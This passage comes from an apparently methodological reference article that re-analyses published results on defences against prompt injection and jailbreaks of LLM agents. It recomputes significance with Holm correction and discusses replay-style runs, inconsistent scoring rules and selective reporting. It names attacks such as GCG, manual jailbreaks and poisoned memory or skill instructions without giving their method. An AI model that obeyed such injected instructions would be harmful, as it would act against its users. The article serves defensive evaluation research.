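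Another problem is that the 40 runs repeat one attack at temperature zero. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a paper on measurement in agent security, calls identical requests under such settings replays rather than new draws from the model. Accordingly, almost every cell in Leong's table is 0 of 40 or 40 of 40. Comparing a 0 of 40 cell with a 40 of 40 cell gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²³, but this applies only to repeats of the same scenario on the same machine. Memory Sandbox worked on all seven models whose results Leong could reproduce. A sign test that counts each model as one observation gives p = 0.016, which rises to 0.09 after correcting for six defences. Leong also notes that the effective sample size is closer to the number of models than to the total number of runs.

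### Three tables tested again

The shares above come from different tests, so they can't be averaged into an estimate. The estimate below is this reference's own calculation. For a fairer comparison, it applies one test to three published tables for which both the rates and the number of cases are known.

- The guardrail results of Wang and colleagues on Llama-3-8B cover the five guardrails compared earlier, with 100 to 1,000 cases per attack. The comparisons between guardrails use nine attacks, and the comparisons with no guardrail use six.
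- The 18 effects on Agent Security Bench come from the first of the two seeds that Bounite and Iklassov used, with 400 cases each, or fewer where some runs failed.
- The SkillShield results are the average ASRs for harmful code over six models. They cover six versions of SkillShield, five rival defences and no defence.

The calculation has four steps.

1. Turn each rate back into a count. An ASR of 14.3% on 600 cases, for example, is 86 successful attacks.
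2. Test each difference as if the two defences had faced separate cases, using Fisher's exact test or its normal approximation.
3. Apply Holm's correction within each table, separately for comparisons with no defence and comparisons between defences. The correction covers every comparison, including those in which the defence did harm.
4. Count the measured gains and the share of them that are still significant. Comparisons in which both rates are 5% or lower form a group of their own.

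SkillShield's 1,620 test requests are four wordings each of 405 basic cases, and all six models received them. Treating the resulting 9,720 outcomes as independent would exaggerate the precision, so the calculation assumes only 405 independent observations per defence. This is correct if all 24 outcomes for each basic case agree; otherwise, it understates the precision.

The published tables don't show how far pairing would help or how much the results would change in a new run, so the last column gives a range. The upper end assumes the best possible pairing, in which every case with a changed outcome favours the same defence. The lower end keeps the unpaired test, which already allows for random variation that affects each case separately. It also adds a random shift to each ASR, with a standard deviation of 2 points, to allow for variation that affects a whole run at once. For Llama-3.1-8B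 on Agent Security Bench, the variation between seeds implies a shared shift of about 1.6 points, so 2 points is slightly pessimistic. It is much too pessimistic for rates close to zero, which have little room to move.

| Type of gain | Measured gains | Survive | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Over no defence** | 39 | 26 (67%) | 18 to 33 (46% to 85%) |
| Guardrails | 18 | 10 | 4 to 13 |
| Agent Security Bench | 11 | 7 | 5 to 10 |
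| SkillShield and its rivals | 10 | 9 | 9 to 10 |
| **Over another defence** | 81 | 39 (48%) | 32 to 51 (40% to 63%) |
| Guardrails | 53 | 18 | 12 to 23 |
| SkillShield | 28 | 21 | 20 to 28 |
| **Both rates 5% or lower** (guardrails) | 32 | 2 (6%) | 0 to 2 (0% to 6%) |

About two-thirds of the gains over no defence survive. Survival depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the gain. A 5.5-point reduction for manual jailbreaks survives with 1,000 cases, while an 11-point reduction under the GCG attack fails with 100. On Agent Security Bench, seven gains survive here, compared with four under the margin test. The extra three are reductions of 14.8 to 18.5 points on agents whose individual verdicts change a lot between seeds.

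The 48% figure for gains over another defence overstates the strength of the typical claim, because many of the comparisons involve a weak defence. Eighteen gains of one guardrail over another survive at rates above 5%. In 16 of them, one of the three leading guardrails beats SmoothLLM or Llama Guard, and the other two are between SmoothLLM and Llama Guard. None is a gain of one leading guardrail over another, which is consistent with the earlier rank tests.

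SkillShield shows the same pattern. Of its 21 surviving gains, 10 belong to the narrowest version, and most of the rest are over the two weakest rivals. Neither the default version nor the intermediate one, which covers a group of related attack classes, has a surviving gain over Llama Guard 3. The intermediate version came closest, with ASRs 6.5 and 7.3 points lower than Llama Guard 3's. A paired test would probably confirm at least the larger difference. Wu and colleagues give an interval of about ±5 points for the paired difference between the narrowest version and Llama Guard 3. If the intermediate version's results varied as much, 7.3 points would be nearly three standard errors.

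Near zero, only two gains survive, both from the manual jailbreaks. GuardReasoner on outputs let through 2.3% of these jailbreaks, WildGuard let through 0.4%, and GuardReasoner on inputs let through none. Each rate comes from 1,000 cases, which is enough for the gains of WildGuard and GuardReasoner on inputs over GuardReasoner on outputs to survive. The gain of GuardReasoner on inputs over WildGuard doesn't survive, because it is a difference of only four cases. The other 29 gains in this group come from 100 or 315 cases per attack, too few for any of them to survive.

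The three tables were chosen because their counts were available, so they are not a random sample of the literature. The 152 gains also aren't independent, since the same guardrail results appear in several comparisons. Pooling the three types of comparison would give a survival rate of 44%, but that figure mostly reflects how many comparisons of each type the tables contain. As a rough guide, a reader can expect about two in three gains over no defence to survive, between a third and a half of gains over another defence, and very few gains when both rates are near zero. Gains over the best existing defence, which are the ones most often claimed in abstracts, seem less likely to survive than gains over other defences in general.

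The estimate also covers claims about single settings. A claim that a defence is better on average over many attacks can draw on more cases, but the variation between attacks also matters. Wang and colleagues' full table covers nine attacks, and after correction none of its guardrails differed significantly from using no guardrail.

### Real gains that fail

A gain that doesn't survive correction may still be real. WildGuard cut the ASR of the GCG attack from 13% to 2%. The p-value is about 0.005, which would be convincing if this were the only comparison, but it misses Holm's threshold because the table contains 29 others. The uncorrected 95% interval for the gain runs from about 4 to 19 points, and the data fit a large benefit much better than none.

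The sandwich defence on Llama-3.1-8B failed both the margin test and the unpaired test, yet new runs with a test fixed in advance confirmed a gain of 4.8 points. Other gains that failed these tests may also be real. On Qwen3-8B, the warning wrapped around the task lowered the ASR by 4.2 points with one seed and 3.2 with the other. The ASR was only about 10% without the defence, so the warning may have prevented a third or more of the successful attacks. This reduction is unlikely to be noise, though much of it came from the agent not acting at all.

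An experimenter can conclude that a defence is useless only if the interval excludes every gain large enough to matter. Most of the failed comparisons in the three tables are too imprecise for that. With 100 cases per defence and rates around 10%, the interval extends more than 8 points either way.

### Significant gains that disappear

A gain that passes the significance test may not reproduce either. One of Leong's nine significant reductions came from adding security rules to the system prompt, which cut successful attacks on Qwen-3.5-122B from 40 of 40 runs to none. On a freshly started machine, with the same weights and prompts, the model no longer followed the malicious instruction even without a defence (0 of 5 runs). Leong couldn't find the cause and doesn't count the result as a stable effect of the defence. The 40 original runs had all used one long-running server process, so they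 could not reveal the problem. Three of the ten significant comparisons involve results that didn't reproduce in a later environment.

Different scoring rules can produce equally convincing gaps. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attacks in two ways. A rule based only on which tool the agent called gave an ASR of 21.7%, while a rule based on both the tool and its arguments gave 1.2%. If one team had used the first rule for an old defence and another team had used the second for a new one, the 20-point gap would have passed every test in the calculation above, although the agents had behaved identically. Even a real, well-measured gain against a fixed attack may disappear when a stronger attacker adapts to the defence.

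### What papers report

Most papers don't give readers enough information to carry out these checks. Bounite and Iklassov cite *Attack Success Rate Is Not a Number* by Pathade, Pawar and Patil (2026), which found that most papers on agent security report neither variance nor repeated runs, and that single runs rank defences in the wrong order. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a review of a broader literature that includes agents used for cyber defence, reports that 18% of papers include some measure of consistency. That figure also counts papers that tested different prompts or model configurations, so the share that repeated the same test may be lower.

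Inconsistent metrics make it harder to combine results from different papers. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found papers that count an attack as successful when a malicious record enters the agent's memory, and others that require the agent to act on it. Some papers count a success if any one of several altered prompts works. The survey concludes that nobody can rank two injection defences without rerunning both, because the published numbers share neither a benchmark nor a metric.

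Some papers report variation but compare it with the wrong quantity. *AgentCanary* (2026), a benchmark for agents in realistic software environments, gives standard deviations over four runs for two models. It notes that they are small relative to the full range of scores and concludes that the differences between models and settings are not artefacts of the judge. On one of those models, GLM-5, one defence raised the overall score from 61.6 to 64.1 and another raised it to 62.8. Whether the 1.2-point gain exceeds the noise depends on its standard error, not on the range of scores in the rest of the table.

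Denominators can also change without the reader noticing. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tests attacks made through the add-on instructions that agents load, and one of its ASRs counts only cases in which the agent completed the user's task. One combination of agent and model reached 100% on this measure in one domain, but the paper warns that only three cases there counted. Three successful attacks in three cases are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%.

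A small study can still report its uncertainty well. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) compared a redesigned healthcare agent with an insecure one, using 20 attack scenarios of each type on five models. It gives Wilson intervals and McNemar tests, and notes that the 100 trials aren't independent because all five models faced the same 20 scenarios. As a check, it counts how many of the five models each scenario succeeded against and uses a sign test to compare those counts. It also notes that an ASR of 20% for a single model has an interval from roughly 8% to 42%. Most authors could add all of this without running new experiments.

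### Selective reporting and inflated gains

The calculation so far uses the published numbers as they are, but authors choose which numbers to publish. Bounite and Iklassov describe an evaluator who wants a favourable result and controls the seed, the order of the tools and which run to report. These choices can matter even if nobody fakes any data.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR has a standard deviation of 2.1 points between seeds. If an author runs a useless defence with five seeds and reports the lowest ASR, the defence will appear to lower the ASR by about 2.4 points on average. Also choosing the highest of five undefended runs as the baseline raises this to 4.9 points. The median effect in the original Agent Security Bench paper was 2.75 points. There is no evidence that its runs were selected in this way, but a reader who sees only one value per defence cannot check.

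Selection also happens between defences, because researchers are more likely to write up an idea that worked. Suppose one in five of the defences they try lowers the ASR by 3 points, and the others do nothing. In the experiments with planted effects, McNemar's test on single runs of Llama-3.1-8B detected a 3-point effect 29.5% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 59 of the 200 useful defences would show a significant gain. About 20 of the 800 useless ones would too, since 2.5% would seem to help by chance. If only significant gains were published, about a quarter of the published defences would be useless. With six runs per group, the randomisation test detected every planted 3-point effect, and the share of useless defences would fall to about 9%.

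Even the real gains among these would look too large. With single runs of this agent, a measured gain has to reach about 4.5 points to be significant. A defence with a true gain of 2 points can reach that only when chance pushes the measured gain to more than twice the true one. If the measurements are roughly normal with a standard error of 2.3 points, the significant gains average about 5.7 points, nearly three times the true gain. This bias, called the winner's curse, shrinks as statistical power rises and is negligible for a true gain of 10 points. A second team that plans its experiment around an inflated published gain will use too few cases and may wrongly conclude that the defence doesn't work.

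The three tables are only weak evidence of such selection. In the two tables from papers that mainly tested other people's defences, 17 of 29 gains over no defence survived, compared with 9 of 10 in the SkillShield table. But the SkillShield experiment averaged over six models and had larger gains to detect, which could explain the difference without any selection.

For six of their 18 combinations, Bounite and Iklassov specified the runs and the analysis in advance and committed to reporting every result. Leong also registered the comparisons in advance, but later dropped seven of them after seeing that one undefended model had an ASR of zero. Leong reports that keeping them would have raised the number of significant results from 10 to 12. Readers can judge this change because they know the original plan. Without such a plan, anyone who recalculates a p-value from a published table has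 to assume that the authors discarded no other runs, seeds or defences. This assumption makes the survival rates above more likely to be too high than too low.
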